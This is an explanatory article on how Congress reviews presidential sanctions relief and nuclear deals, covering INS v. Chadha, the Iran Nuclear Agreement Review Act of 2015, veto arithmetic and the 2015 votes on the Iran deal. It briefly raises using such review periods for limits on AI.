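# Congressional Review of Sanctions Relief and Nuclear Deals, and Its Use for Limits on AI

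## How Congress can review a president's decision, and why blocking it usually takes two thirds

Congressional review is a procedure in United States law that requires a president to notify Congress of certain planned decisions and then wait a fixed number of days, called the review period, before carrying them out. During that period, Congress can vote to stop the action. The leading examples are two foreign-policy laws. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 (INARA) covers nuclear deals with Iran and the sanctions relief that goes with them. Section 216 of the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017 covers sanctions relief for Russia. Older laws apply related procedures to arms sales and civil nuclear agreements. Congress could write the same kind of review period into limits on advanced AI, or on exports of the chips it runs on, if it wanted those limits to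 outlast a change of mind in the White House. How much that would achieve depends a good deal on how the review period has worked for sanctions.

A president who wants to ease sanctions will normally veto a measure that forbids it, so Congress usually needs two thirds of both chambers to stop him. That threshold follows from INS v. Chadha, a 1983 Supreme Court decision that Congress can't overturn an executive action without passing a measure in both chambers and sending it to the president to sign or veto.

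### How the United States imposes and eases sanctions

Sanctions are legal restrictions on dealings with a foreign country, company or person. They may freeze the target's assets in the United States, forbid Americans to trade with it or bar its officials from entering the United States. *U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, distinguishes primary sanctions, which apply to the target itself, from secondary sanctions, which are meant to deter third parties, such as foreign banks, from dealing with the target.

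Congress requires some sanctions by law, and these are called statutory sanctions. The newest large batch comes from the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026. While the bill was before the Senate, the White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) described it as requiring sanctions on Russian officials and financial institutions.

Other sanctions come from the president alone, by executive order. The usual basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate a broad range of international transactions. President Clinton declared one over Iran in March 1995, and presidents have renewed it every year since. President Trump relied on that declaration in 2018 when he reimposed sanctions after leaving the 2015 nuclear deal. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International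 Emergency Economic Powers Act*, found that presidents had invoked the act in 69 emergencies by mid-January 2024, of which 39 were still in force. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but the ruling did not concern sanctions.

Who can lift a sanction depends largely on how it was imposed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026), a president has sole power to change or revoke the orders he issues under emergency powers. He cannot lift sanctions required by statute until the statute's conditions are met or Congress changes the law. Many people and companies are sanctioned under several authorities at once, so lifting the sanctions under one authority may leave all of them still sanctioned under another.

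A president can ease sanctions in three ways. Termination ends them. For an executive order, revocation is enough. For statutory sanctions the conditions can be severe: most of the Iran sanctions law of 2010 lapses only 30 days after the president certifies to Congress that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism, has given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles, and has verifiably dismantled those it had. Delisting is the equivalent for a single person or company, which comes off the Treasury Department's sanctions list. Even very old and heavy restrictions can go this way. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that in August 2026 the State Department revoked the terrorist designation of the al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian armed group, and removed Syria from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. (One of the legal routes off that list for a country has a small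 review period of its own, a 45-day notice to Congress.)

A waiver suspends a statutory sanction but leaves it in law, under authority that the sanctions law itself grants. The test for a waiver is often loose. The 2010 law that requires missiles to be dismantled before its sanctions end also lets the president waive many of those sanctions if he determines that a waiver is in the national interest. The strict conditions for termination therefore restrain a president much less than they seem to.

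A license from the Treasury, or from the Commerce Department for some exports, permits dealings that would otherwise be illegal. A general license covers a class of transactions. The Treasury has used one, for example, to let suppliers provide Iranians with telecommunications equipment that gets around their government's internet shutdowns. Most licenses are routine, but a broad enough one can give the target much of the relief that ending the sanctions would. Section 216 seems to have been written with this in mind. The *Russia Sanctions Review Act of 2017*, as reprinted by the House of Representatives, requires notice of terminations, waivers for particular persons and any license that "significantly alters" American foreign policy toward Russia.

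Congress gave presidents this flexibility deliberately. The Congressional Research Service observes that both presidents and legislators have wanted sanctions to respond quickly to events, and a threat works better if the person making it can also withdraw it. But the same discretion lets a president lift sanctions that Congress meant to keep, and for half a century Congress had an easy remedy.

### The legislative veto and its end in 1983

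The remedy was the legislative veto, a clause in a statute that allowed one chamber, or both together, to cancel an executive act by a resolution that did not go to the president. In 1929 President Hoover asked for authority to reorganize the government and offered Congress a power of review in return. Congress enacted the first such clause in 1932. Franklin Roosevelt accepted more than 30 in wartime laws in exchange for exceptional powers. By 1975, according to a count quoted in the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress had put 295 veto procedures into 196 statutes. Later in the decade it added more in laws on national emergencies, arms sales and nuclear exports.

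Presidents submitted 115 reorganization plans under these clauses, and Congress rejected 23. Presidents also made several hundred proposals to delay spending. One chamber or the other struck down 65 of them, and the executive branch did not protest.

The case that ended this practice was about deportation, not foreign policy. Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he had lived in the country for over seven years, was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if he had to leave. The immigration statute gave either chamber of Congress until the end of its next session to object. In December 1975, three days before that deadline, the House passed a resolution against six of the 340 suspensions its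 committee had reviewed, including Chadha's. Members had no printed text, held no debate and took no recorded vote.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of the nine justices, held the clause unconstitutional. He reasoned that the House's resolution was legislation in substance because it had changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress. The Constitution allows only one way to legislate. Both chambers pass a measure, the president signs or vetoes it, and a vetoed measure becomes law only if two thirds of each chamber pass it again. Where the framers wanted one chamber to act alone, as in impeachments or the Senate's approval of treaties, the Constitution says so. James Madison worried that Congress might avoid the president's veto by calling a law a "resolution", and the convention added a clause to prevent it.

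Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result, but for the narrower reason that the House had acted like a court, and he would not have ruled on other legislative vetoes. Justice Byron White dissented. He thought the ruling would invalidate nearly 200 statutory provisions and leave Congress with a poor choice between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving up control.

The ruling left Congress free to use "report and wait" laws, a type the Court had approved in 1941. Burger noted that the immigration statute still worked as one without the one-chamber veto. Under such a law, the executive reports a decision, which cannot take effect for a set time, and Congress can use that time to pass an ordinary law. In 1973, Congress used such a wait to hold up new rules of evidence for the federal courts, which it then revised. Modern review laws, including INARA and section 216, are of this type.

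White argued that a waiting period gives Congress no assurance of checking the power it has handed over if it can block a decision only by passing a new statute each time. He lost on the constitutional question but appears to have been right about the practical effect. For example, the law on national emergencies had allowed Congress to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs only the approval of both chambers. After *Chadha*, Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and Casey and colleagues judge that the change made an emergency significantly harder to terminate. In a February 2026 opinion quoted by Amar (2026) in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that power once granted may be "almost impossible for Congress to retrieve", because presidents have every reason to veto the bill that takes it back.

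### Counting the votes

Since 1983, the tool for stopping an action the president has reported to Congress has been the joint resolution of disapproval. Both chambers must pass it, and it blocks the action only if the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto.

The first obstacle is the Senate, whose rules set no general limit on debate. Opponents can keep a measure from a vote until three fifths of the Senate, 60 of 100 members, vote for cloture, which ends debate. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015) notes that supporters may need those 60 votes twice, once to take the resolution up and once to reach a vote on it, although adopting it then takes only a simple majority. Some statutes avoid this with an expedited procedure, which limits debate and lets a majority force the vote. INARA has none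 for the first vote on a deal. Even when a statute includes such a procedure, either chamber can change how it applies there, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules.

An expedited procedure does not remove the president's veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, so either 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to preserve the president's action. Thirty-four senators are about 6 percent of the 535 members of Congress. Both parties have held at least that many Senate seats in every Congress since 1967, so a president who keeps his own party's senators together can block an override.

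Absences have a small effect on both votes. Cloture takes three fifths of the whole Senate, or 60 votes, so a senator who stays away helps the side that wants to prevent a vote. An override takes two thirds of the senators present and voting, so if 90 vote, 60 can override the veto and 31 can sustain it.

A resolution of disapproval backed by 60 senators and 250 representatives, a large bipartisan majority by current standards, would still fall short of the votes needed to override a veto. Before 1983, many statutes let a simple majority of one chamber block the president's decision.

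### If the action fails unless Congress approves it

Congress could instead adopt an approval rule, under which the president's action lapses unless both chambers pass a joint resolution in favor of it. This satisfies *Chadha* because the resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president. A veto is not an obstacle, since the president wants the resolution to pass. The table compares the rules, assuming that every member votes, that the vice president breaks Senate ties in the president's favor and, except in the last row, that a simple Senate majority can force a vote.

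| Rule | Votes that stop the action | Votes that save it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative veto by either chamber (before 1983) | 51 senators or 218 representatives | 50 senators and 218 representatives |
| Legislative veto by both chambers (before 1983) | 51 senators and 218 representatives | 50 senators or 218 representatives |
| Joint resolution of disapproval, vetoed | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives |
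| Approval rule with expedited procedure | 51 senators or 218 representatives | 50 senators and 218 representatives |
| Approval rule without expedited procedure | 41 senators or 218 representatives | 60 senators and 218 representatives |

An approval rule gives opponents of the president's decision roughly the power they had under the old one-chamber veto, and more if the Senate has no expedited procedure. It also stops the president if congressional leaders never schedule a vote, whereas a disapproval rule would let him proceed.

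INARA and section 216 also use the phrase "joint resolution of approval," but there the resolution only lets the president act before the review period ends. If Congress does nothing, he may go ahead once the period ends.

Congress tried the stricter rule in 1948, when it barred the Attorney General from canceling a deportation unless both chambers voted to approve the cancellation. Within a year, the House Judiciary Committee reported that voting on thousands of individual cases was unworkable. That objection applies little to rare and large decisions, such as a nuclear agreement. The spending law of 1974 made this distinction by requiring a new law to cancel funds permanently but letting a temporary delay stand unless one chamber objected.

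Speed is a more serious objection. A president bargaining with a foreign government can offer less if 41 senators may block the result, and the other side will know it. Congress also has to enact the approval rule in the first place, which takes a willing president or two thirds of both chambers. Judging by history, presidents accept review mainly when it comes with power they want. The Graham act looks like a recent example. The White House backed the bill because it strengthened the president's position in negotiations with Russia. In its endorsement of the *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026* (2026), the advocacy group FDD Action noted that the president could end the measures only after a peace agreement and subject to congressional review.

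### What a review period can do without a blocking vote

Since two thirds is usually out of reach, the case for a review period under a disapproval rule has to rest on its other effects. The history of INARA and section 216 can be used to test four claimed effects, all of which depend on the president sending Congress the notice. The first is delay. A president who must wait 30 days, or 60 in the summer, cannot present relief as an accomplished fact, and his opponents gain time to organize. (In 2015 a disapproval passed and vetoed at the last moment would have stretched the wait on the Iran deal to 82 days.) The second is disclosure, because the president must hand over the agreement and its annexes, or a report giving his reasons, which he might have preferred to keep to himself. Third, signed certifications are supposed to make a weak case riskier to present, since the president or a cabinet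 secretary has to vouch for facts that may later prove false. Fourth, recorded votes are supposed to make members answer to their voters and force the president to use up favors holding the 34 senators he needs to sustain a veto, though without an expedited procedure the only recorded vote may be the one on cloture.

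## The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015

By early 2015, the United States and five other powers (Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia) were negotiating a deal under which Iran would limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama did not plan to ask Congress to approve the deal, and neither of the steps he intended to take required a vote. He would make the deal as a political commitment, a promise between governments that is not binding in international law, and he would ease American sanctions with waivers that the sanctions laws already allowed.

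This bothered many members of Congress, including Democrats who wanted the talks to succeed. Congress had passed four sanctions measures since 2010, and members of both parties credited them with bringing Iran into negotiations. Senator Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat who had helped write them, said he had never expected a president to waive the sanctions wholesale without Congress, but the laws' waiver provisions did not rule this out. Representative Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in a debate printed in the Congressional Record (2015) that a president could waive the sanctions the day after reaching a deal. Royce said the president would not have to show Congress the text, give it time to respond, or certify later that Iran was complying, and that Congress had no quick way to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated.

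### From Senator Corker's draft to the enacted law

On February 27, 2015, Bob Corker, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, introduced a first version of the act, the U.S. Senate's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015). He and his 11 co-sponsors were six Republicans, five Democrats and an independent. Al-Monitor (2015), which had obtained a copy, reported that the bill would let Congress vote on a deal without requiring it to, and that sanctions relief could go ahead if Congress did nothing. Opponents of a deal would therefore have to act to stop it. The bill also had no expedited procedure for the first vote on a deal, only for a later bill to restore sanctions. Both weaknesses were in the bill from the first draft and were not concessions to the White House.

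The White House threatened a veto anyway, arguing that limits on the president's powers could damage the talks. On April 14 the committee replaced the draft with a version that Corker had negotiated with Ben Cardin of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat. Congress enacted that version with few changes.

| Provision | February draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Review period | 60 days | 30 days, or 60 for a deal sent between July 10 and September 7, 2015 |
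| Extra wait if both chambers pass a disapproval | None | 12 days, plus 10 after a veto |
| Ban on statutory sanctions relief | During the review period | Also before the president sends the deal |
| Regular certification that Iran has not backed or committed terrorism against Americans | Required | Dropped, with fuller reports on terrorism instead |
| Non-binding deals | Not mentioned | Expressly covered |
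| President's deadline for deciding whether a breach is material | 10 days | 30 days |

According to The Iran Primer's *Congress Acts*, Obama backed off his veto threat after the committee shortened the review period and dropped the terrorism certification. The shorter period did not apply in the end, because the negotiators finished on July 14, after the cutoff. Congress instead got the 60 days of the original draft and a possible 22 more.

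The terrorism certification mattered much more. At the committee's April 14 session, transcribed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Business Meeting* (2015), Cardin explained that the president would be unable to make the certification and that Congress could then use the expedited procedure to restore sanctions, so Iran could lose its sanctions relief even if it kept all its nuclear commitments. Senator John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, moved to put the certification back. Corker said he agreed with it but voted no because he had promised to give it up. The amendment lost 13 to 6, and the committee then approved the bill 19 to 0.

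Senators disagreed about who had given way. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, thought the late changes had made the bill harmless to the negotiations. Corker said the administration had relented within the previous two hours because it had counted the senators who would vote for the bill. Both are probably right, because a president facing a majority large enough to override his veto has good reason to settle for the mildest text he can get. Earlier presidents had accepted review clauses in exchange for new powers, but INARA gave Obama none, and he seems to have signed it because he could not stop it.

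The full Senate took up the bill as part of an unrelated House tax measure about volunteer firefighters. Several senators wanted to add certifications on terrorism, missiles, human rights and imprisoned Americans. Cardin warned during the debate that any of these would be a "poison pill" that would kill either the bill or the talks (Congressional Record, *Protecting Volunteer Firefighters and Emergency Responders Act*, 2015). Tom Cotton of Arkansas wanted to make a deal conditional on Iran giving up its nuclear program entirely, and Marco Rubio of Florida wanted Iran to recognize Israel's right to exist. Majority Leader Mitch McConnell, a fellow Republican, kept both proposals from debate because he feared they would wreck the bipartisan agreement, according to The Daily Signal's *Senate Votes to Give Congress Review Over Iran Nuclear Deal*. The Senate voted 93 to 6 to end debate, which also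 disposed of pending amendments that were not germane (Isaacs, *Iran Bill Passes Senate*, 2015). The enacted law also omits Corker and Cardin's own proposal to make the president submit the Persian text of a deal.

The Senate passed the bill 98 to 1 on May 7, with Cotton casting the only vote against it. The House passed it 400 to 25 on May 14, and Obama signed it on May 22.

### What counts as an agreement

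The president must notify Congress after he reaches an "agreement", which the U.S. Congress' *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015) defines very broadly. The agreement must relate to Iran's nuclear program, and it must include the United States or commit it to do something. It counts "regardless of the form it takes, whether a political commitment or otherwise", and whether or not it is legally binding. The definition also covers annexes, side agreements, implementing materials, technical understandings and related agreements, including ones made earlier or later. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's guide, *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, describes the definition as covering all possible types of agreement on the subject.

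Under this wording, a president cannot avoid review by leaving a document unsigned, calling it a memorandum or moving the sensitive terms into a side letter. If the United States promised Iran something other than sanctions relief in return for nuclear limits, the president would still have to send Congress the text.

The definition excludes deals about anything other than the nuclear program, as well as relief that a president grants on his own initiative, without any understanding with Iran. The act does not name anyone to settle disputes over the definition, and the president is the first to judge whether he has reached an agreement. The definition came into dispute again with the Iran memorandum of 2026.

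Congress exempted the Joint Plan of Action, the interim deal of November 2013, from nearly all of the act's requirements. Iran was already receiving some sanctions relief under that deal, and without the exemption the act could have cut off that relief during the negotiations. The same exemption covers the joint statement of April 2, 2015, which announced the framework for a final deal.

The drafters also narrowed the exception to prevent abuse. The February bill would have exempted any extension of the interim deal, so a president could have used an extension to add new sanctions relief. The enacted text exempts only extensions that are "materially identical". New waivers under the interim deal are exempt from the freeze only if the president issues them at least 45 days before sending Congress the final agreement. A separate clause excludes any final agreement from the exception, even one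 concluded before the act became law.

### From transmission to the end of the freeze

The president must send an agreement and all related materials to four committees in each chamber and to the congressional leaders within five calendar days of reaching it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation listed this deadline first among the failings of the February draft, which it considered a poor review process even apart from the diplomatic risks.

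When the president submits the text, he must certify that the deal meets American non-proliferation objectives and does not jeopardize "the common defense and security". He must also certify that Iran will not use the nuclear activities it keeps for any military purpose, including research.

The Secretary of State adds a report on how well the United States will be able to verify Iran's compliance and whether the deal's safeguards are adequate. The report also assesses whether the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, has the access, money, staff and authority to do its part. The act requires the Secretary to assume that Iran could use every method of concealment the deal does not expressly forbid and could depart from standard practice to obstruct inspectors. The report is public except for a classified annex. Committees can also ask the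 State, Energy and Defense Departments for their views on the safeguards, which lets members find out whether one department is less confident than another.

Congress then has 30 calendar days for hearings and a vote. The 60-day exception applies only to specific dates in 2015, so a deal that reaches Congress in the summer of any later year gets 30 days. Corker and Cardin said on the record that they both understood the review period to start only when the president has handed over everything, including classified annexes.

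During this time the president may not waive, suspend, reduce or otherwise limit statutory sanctions on Iran under the deal. The ban applies "prior to and during" the transmission period as well as during the review. This may be the most important improvement on the February draft, because a ban that began only with transmission would let a president grant relief first and send the documents late. At least on paper, withholding the documents now only prolongs the ban.

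If both chambers pass a joint resolution of disapproval, the ban continues for 12 days. That covers the ten days, not counting Sundays, that the Constitution gives a president to sign or veto a measure. After a veto the ban lasts ten more days so that Congress can attempt an override. The Congressional Research Service worked out the latest possible dates for the 2015 deal:

| Event | Latest date |
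|---|---|
| President sends the deal (actual date) | July 19 |
| Both chambers pass a disapproval | September 17 |
| President vetoes it | September 29 |
| Both chambers override the veto | October 9 |
| President may begin to waive sanctions if the override fails | October 10 |

If Congress passed nothing by September 17, the president could act the next day. The Congressional Research Service read the law to mean that completing one step early moved up the later ones, so opponents who wanted the longest delay had an incentive to pass their resolution at the last moment.

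If Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval, the relief is permanently barred. If it enacts a resolution of approval, the relief can begin immediately. If it enacts neither, the president regains his power to waive sanctions when the freeze ends.

### What the act leaves alone

Even an enacted disapproval would not cancel the agreement. The act does not require a vote for an agreement to begin, and it leaves intact the president's power to negotiate and enter into executive agreements, apart from the restrictions on carrying them out. Obama could still have joined the 2015 deal, and the other five powers could have lifted their own sanctions, but he could not have waived the sanctions that Congress had written into law. The deal might then have collapsed, but that would have been the decision of Iran or the other parties.

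The freeze also covers only statutory sanctions. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out in May 2015 that Obama could generally still waive sanctions imposed by executive order during the review. This gap was limited for Iran because Congress had enacted so many of the sanctions itself. If all the sanctions on a country came from executive orders, a freeze written this way would not block any relief.

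Nor does the act limit Senate debate on a disapproval, so 41 senators can spare the president the need for a veto.

### Duties that continue after the review

Corker considered the later obligations a major part of the bill. He was thinking of an earlier nuclear arrangement with North Korea, on which he believed nobody had followed through. Under INARA, the president must give Congress credible information about a potentially significant breach within 10 days of receiving it. He then has 30 days to decide whether the breach is material, meaning that it substantially helps Iran's nuclear program, shortens its path to a weapon or undermines the deal. Every 180 days, he must also report on Iran's broader conduct, including centrifuge research, ballistic missiles, money laundering, support for terrorism and human rights.

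Every 90 days the president must also determine whether he can certify four things:

- Iran is fully and verifiably carrying out the agreement.
- Iran has committed no material breach, or has cured any it committed.
- Iran has taken no action, open or covert, that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons program.
- Suspending the sanctions is proportionate to Iran's steps and "vital to the national security interests of the United States".

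The last item is a judgment about American policy, so a president who dislikes the deal can decline to certify even while Iran complies.

If the president does not certify, or reports a material breach that Iran has not cured, the party leaders have 60 days to introduce a bill restoring the sanctions. The act sets the bill's title and wording, with a blank for the laws concerned. If a committee has not acted on the bill within ten working days of its chamber, the bill is taken out of its hands. The House then debates it for two hours and the Senate for at most ten. Neither chamber may amend the bill, and each can pass it by a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service noted that the House may vote only once on whether to take up such a bill for the same agreement, and that it was unclear whether a second, different breach would allow another attempt.

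Congress thus put its expedited procedure on the later bill, where it is less useful. A president who defends the deal will certify Iran's compliance, so the procedure never becomes available. If he admits a breach but wants to preserve the deal, he can veto the bill. A president who wants the sanctions back can end the waivers himself. The procedure would matter mainly to a president who wanted Congress to share the decision or to forbid his successors from waiving the same sanctions again under the deal.

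### A say for Congress, or the treaty rule reversed

Supporters said the act gave Congress a role it had lacked. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat who favored the talks, argued that Congress was bound to get involved because the deal concerned sanctions it had imposed. He thought an orderly review would be better for everyone, including Iran, than a free-for-all. Royce said Secretary of State John Kerry would bargain harder if he knew he had to take the result to Congress. Some Democrats feared the bill would instead hurt the negotiations. Representative Keith Ellison of Minnesota voted no because he thought it would help Iranian hard-liners argue that Washington would never deliver the promised relief.

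Critics on the right objected on constitutional grounds. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. Under INARA, 34 senators can save a deal by sustaining the president's veto. PJ Media's *Senate Passes Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act 98-1* (2015) quotes Cotton's complaint that Obama was reversing the treaty rule by "requiring opponents to get a two-thirds vote to stop his dangerous deal". Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, told the committee that the bill "turns the advice and consent on its head". He later offered an amendment, which he recalls in the Congressional Record, to deem the deal a treaty that needed the Senate's consent, but the Senate rejected it.

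Johnson based his case on State Department guidance for deciding whether an agreement should be a treaty. One consideration is how far the agreement commits the nation as a whole or exposes it to risk, and he had a fair point that a nuclear deal with Iran did both. Another is whether the agreement can take effect without further legislation, which hardly helps his case because Obama could carry out the deal with waivers he already had. Ellison also listed earlier agreements that presidents of both parties had made without Congress stepping in, including the Helsinki accords of 1975 and the Australia Group, a 1985 arrangement to control exports useful for chemical weapons.

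The arithmetic of the objection is correct, but INARA did not create the problem, since opponents of the waivers already needed two thirds to override a veto. Murphy similarly said in committee that Congress could already review a deal and take away the waiver power, and still could after the bill passed. Defeating INARA would not have turned the deal into a treaty. Johnson called the act's role for Congress "incredibly limited" but voted for it because the alternative was no role at all.

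The act added time, documents and signed certifications. It also carried a risk for the deal's opponents, since a failed attempt to block the deal might look like consent. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, raised this on the House floor, and Royce agreed with him that a failure to disapprove could not count as approval. Sherman expected Congress to enact neither a resolution of approval nor one of disapproval, and said that any president from 2017 onward would be free to demand a new negotiation or reactivate the sanctions. By avoiding the treaty process, Obama had given up the protection that a treaty might have offered against his successors.

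Before the House passed the bill, its members already had a good idea of how a vote to override a veto would go. A week earlier, about 150 House Democrats had written to Obama urging him to continue the talks. The names printed in the Congressional Record include five delegates from Washington and the territories, who cannot vote on the passage of laws. The other 145 signers were one short of the number needed to sustain a veto if every member voted. The letter did not promise support for a deal nobody had yet seen. But Steny Hoyer of Maryland, the second-ranking House Democrat, who had not signed it, told the House that he absolutely agreed with its substance.

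## The 2015 votes on the Iran deal and the American exit in 2018

The negotiators finished the final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on July 14, 2015. Obama sent it to Congress on Sunday, July 19, the last day the act allowed, and the 60-day review period began the next morning.

The United Nations Security Council endorsed the deal that same Monday. INARA held up only American sanctions relief, so Obama was free to seek the UN vote on the first day of the review. *How Obama Beat Congress on Iran*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, lists the UN vote among the reasons he won. Kerry could argue that international sanctions would unwind no matter what Congress did, and that rejecting the deal would only isolate the United States. Republicans complained that going to the UN first violated the spirit of the act.

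### From 34 senators to 41

Obama needed either 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain a veto, and in July he could not be sure of either. Richard Durbin of Illinois, who counted votes for the Senate Democrats, initially found that 25 of the caucus's 46 members supported the deal, two opposed it and 19 might vote either way, according to SBS's *Durbin's nuanced operation saved the Iran nuclear deal in the Senate*.

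The White House ran its lobbying from a room in the West Wing basement known as the "anti-war room". *On Iran deal, Obama threw everything into uniting Democrats* (Werner and Pace, 2015) reports that Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, gave Obama the names of 57 House Democrats to call in August, and that he called every one. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist, phoned in to a North Dakota radio show hosted by the brother of an undecided senator.

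A briefing that Durbin arranged for about 30 Senate Democrats may have mattered more than any of this. Ambassadors from the other countries in the deal told the senators there would be no second negotiation. Murphy, who was helping Durbin count votes, thought the briefing was the closest thing the Senate had to a turning point. Groups opposed to the deal, such as the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), promised tens of millions of dollars for advertising. Opponents also won over Chuck Schumer of New York, the likely next leader of the Senate Democrats, but no other senator immediately followed him.

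On September 2, Barbara Mikulski of Maryland became the 34th senator to support the deal. Obama now had enough votes to sustain a veto, but the White House had begun to aim for 41, enough to defeat cloture and keep the resolution from reaching him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran nuclear deal* gives two reasons: a veto would have shown the world a president barely able to get his way, and the process would have dragged on into the UN General Assembly and a deadline for funding the government.

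The new target made some of the deal's supporters uncomfortable, because 98 senators had voted in May for a law meant to give them a vote on the deal. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who backed the deal, said it would be "regrettable" not to hold one. AIPAC pressed Democrats to let the resolution come to a final vote even if they meant to oppose it. Werner and Pace report that senators repeatedly told their leaders they could not join a filibuster. Four more Democrats announced their support on September 8, bringing the total to 42 by Jewish Journal's (2015) count. All 42, including Coons, then voted against cloture.

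### The September votes

McConnell proposed to decide the resolution by a simple majority. Harry Reid of Nevada, the Democratic leader, objected and proposed requiring 60 votes for passage, to which McConnell objected. The floor notes in Senate Democrats' *3:45pm cloture vote on McConnell substitute amendment #2640* show that they settled on a cloture vote instead.

| Date | Chamber and question | Result | Democrats who voted with the Republicans |
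|---|---|---|---|
| September 10 | Senate: end debate on disapproval | 58–42, two short of the 60 needed | 4 |
| September 10 | House: find that Obama had withheld documents | 245–186, adopted | None |
| September 11 | House: approve the deal | 162–269, failed | 25 |
| September 11 | House: bar sanctions relief until January 21, 2017 | 247–186, passed | 2 |
| September 15 | Senate: end debate on disapproval | 56–42, failed | 4 |
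| September 17 | Senate: end debate on disapproval | 56–42, failed | 4 |

All 54 Republican senators voted for cloture on September 10. Davenport (2015), in *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal*, names the four Democrats who joined them as Schumer, Menendez, Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Cardin, who had negotiated the act with Corker. The other 40 Democrats and the two independents voted no. The totals in the later votes were lower only because two Republican presidential candidates missed each one.

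On September 17, McConnell also tried to force a vote on barring sanctions relief until Iran released American prisoners and recognized Israel, but the attempt failed 53 to 45. In May he had kept a similar demand about Israel from debate to protect the bipartisan bill, but bipartisan cooperation had ended by September.

The filibuster meant Obama did not have to veto the disapproval resolution, but Democrats still had to take a position. Reid said that a vote against cloture was a vote for the agreement, as The Hill's *Dems filibuster Iran vote* reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate again fails to advance GOP’s disapproval resolution of Iran deal* (2015) reported that the second vote put Michael Bennet, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden, who all faced voters the next year, on record again. All three won re-election.

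House Republicans had also planned to vote on the resolution of disapproval, the one measure that INARA provides for blocking a deal. They dropped the plan when the resolution began to look short of support in the Senate, and held three other votes instead. One was on a bill to approve the deal, which was meant to fail. Its purpose was to put Democrats on record as supporting the deal, according to Werner and Riechmann (2015) in *Iran nuclear deal survives after Democrats block disapproval vote*. Another was on a bill to bar sanctions relief until the day after Obama's successor took office. Neither bill became law, and the House never voted on the resolution of disapproval.

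The vote on the approval bill also showed that an override would almost certainly have failed, because 162 representatives supported the deal, more than enough to sustain a veto. The deal went ahead even though majorities in both chambers were now on record against it.

### The argument that the review had never begun

Some opponents thought they did not need a vote. The deal required Iran to work with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to settle questions about its past weapons work, and Iran and the agency had made two confidential arrangements to do this. One covered the possible military side of Iran's nuclear program, and the other covered Parchin, a military base where inspectors suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a bomb. Obama's submission to Congress included neither document.

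Kerry told a congressional hearing on July 28 that the administration had not seen the IAEA's agreements with Iran. Wendy Sherman, one of the American negotiators, later said she had seen provisional versions, according to *Access to IAEA Agreements With Iran Gets Controversial* (2015). Corker and Cardin wrote jointly to ask for whatever the administration had. The head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, met senators in August but would not show them the documents, because no country would give the agency confidential information if it passed that information on. Cardin told reporters afterward that the meeting had helped but was no substitute for seeing the text (RFE/RL, 2015).

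Pompeo and Rivkin (2015), in *A side agreement could void the Iran deal*, argued that Obama could not lawfully waive any statutory sanctions because the 60-day review period had not started. (Mike Pompeo, then a Kansas congressman, later became Trump's Secretary of State.) INARA counts side agreements as part of a deal, and they reasoned that without the missing documents Obama had not sent Congress the whole deal. They added that the freeze on waivers would become permanent if the documents did not arrive by September 7. This last claim looks wrong, because that date only decided whether Congress got 60 days or 30.

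*H. Res. 411* (2015) adopted the main argument and declared that the review period "has not commenced". The House still voted the next day on whether to approve the deal. Under *Chadha*, a declaration by one chamber had no legal force.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had run the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, took the argument seriously. His article *The Non-Trivial But Probably Losing Argument That The Iran Review Act Bars* (Goldsmith, 2015) divides it into two questions.

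Goldsmith first asks whether Obama had to send the documents. The act's definition limits an "agreement" to one that includes the United States or commits it to act, and the IAEA's arrangements did neither. But the act also requires the president to send the agreement "including all related materials and annexes". That phrase would be redundant if the definition already covered those materials, so it may create a separate duty to send documents to which the United States is not a party. He finds this reading plausible but less natural.

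Goldsmith also asked what follows if Obama did break that duty. The act bars relief "prior to and during the period for transmission", and by the calendar that five-day period had ended in July. On this reading, the review was completed. The objection is that a president could then escape the freeze by never sending a deal at all, which nobody would accept. Goldsmith found this objection sensible but saw no obvious basis for it in the text. The act is therefore weaker against a president who withholds documents than its drafters probably supposed.

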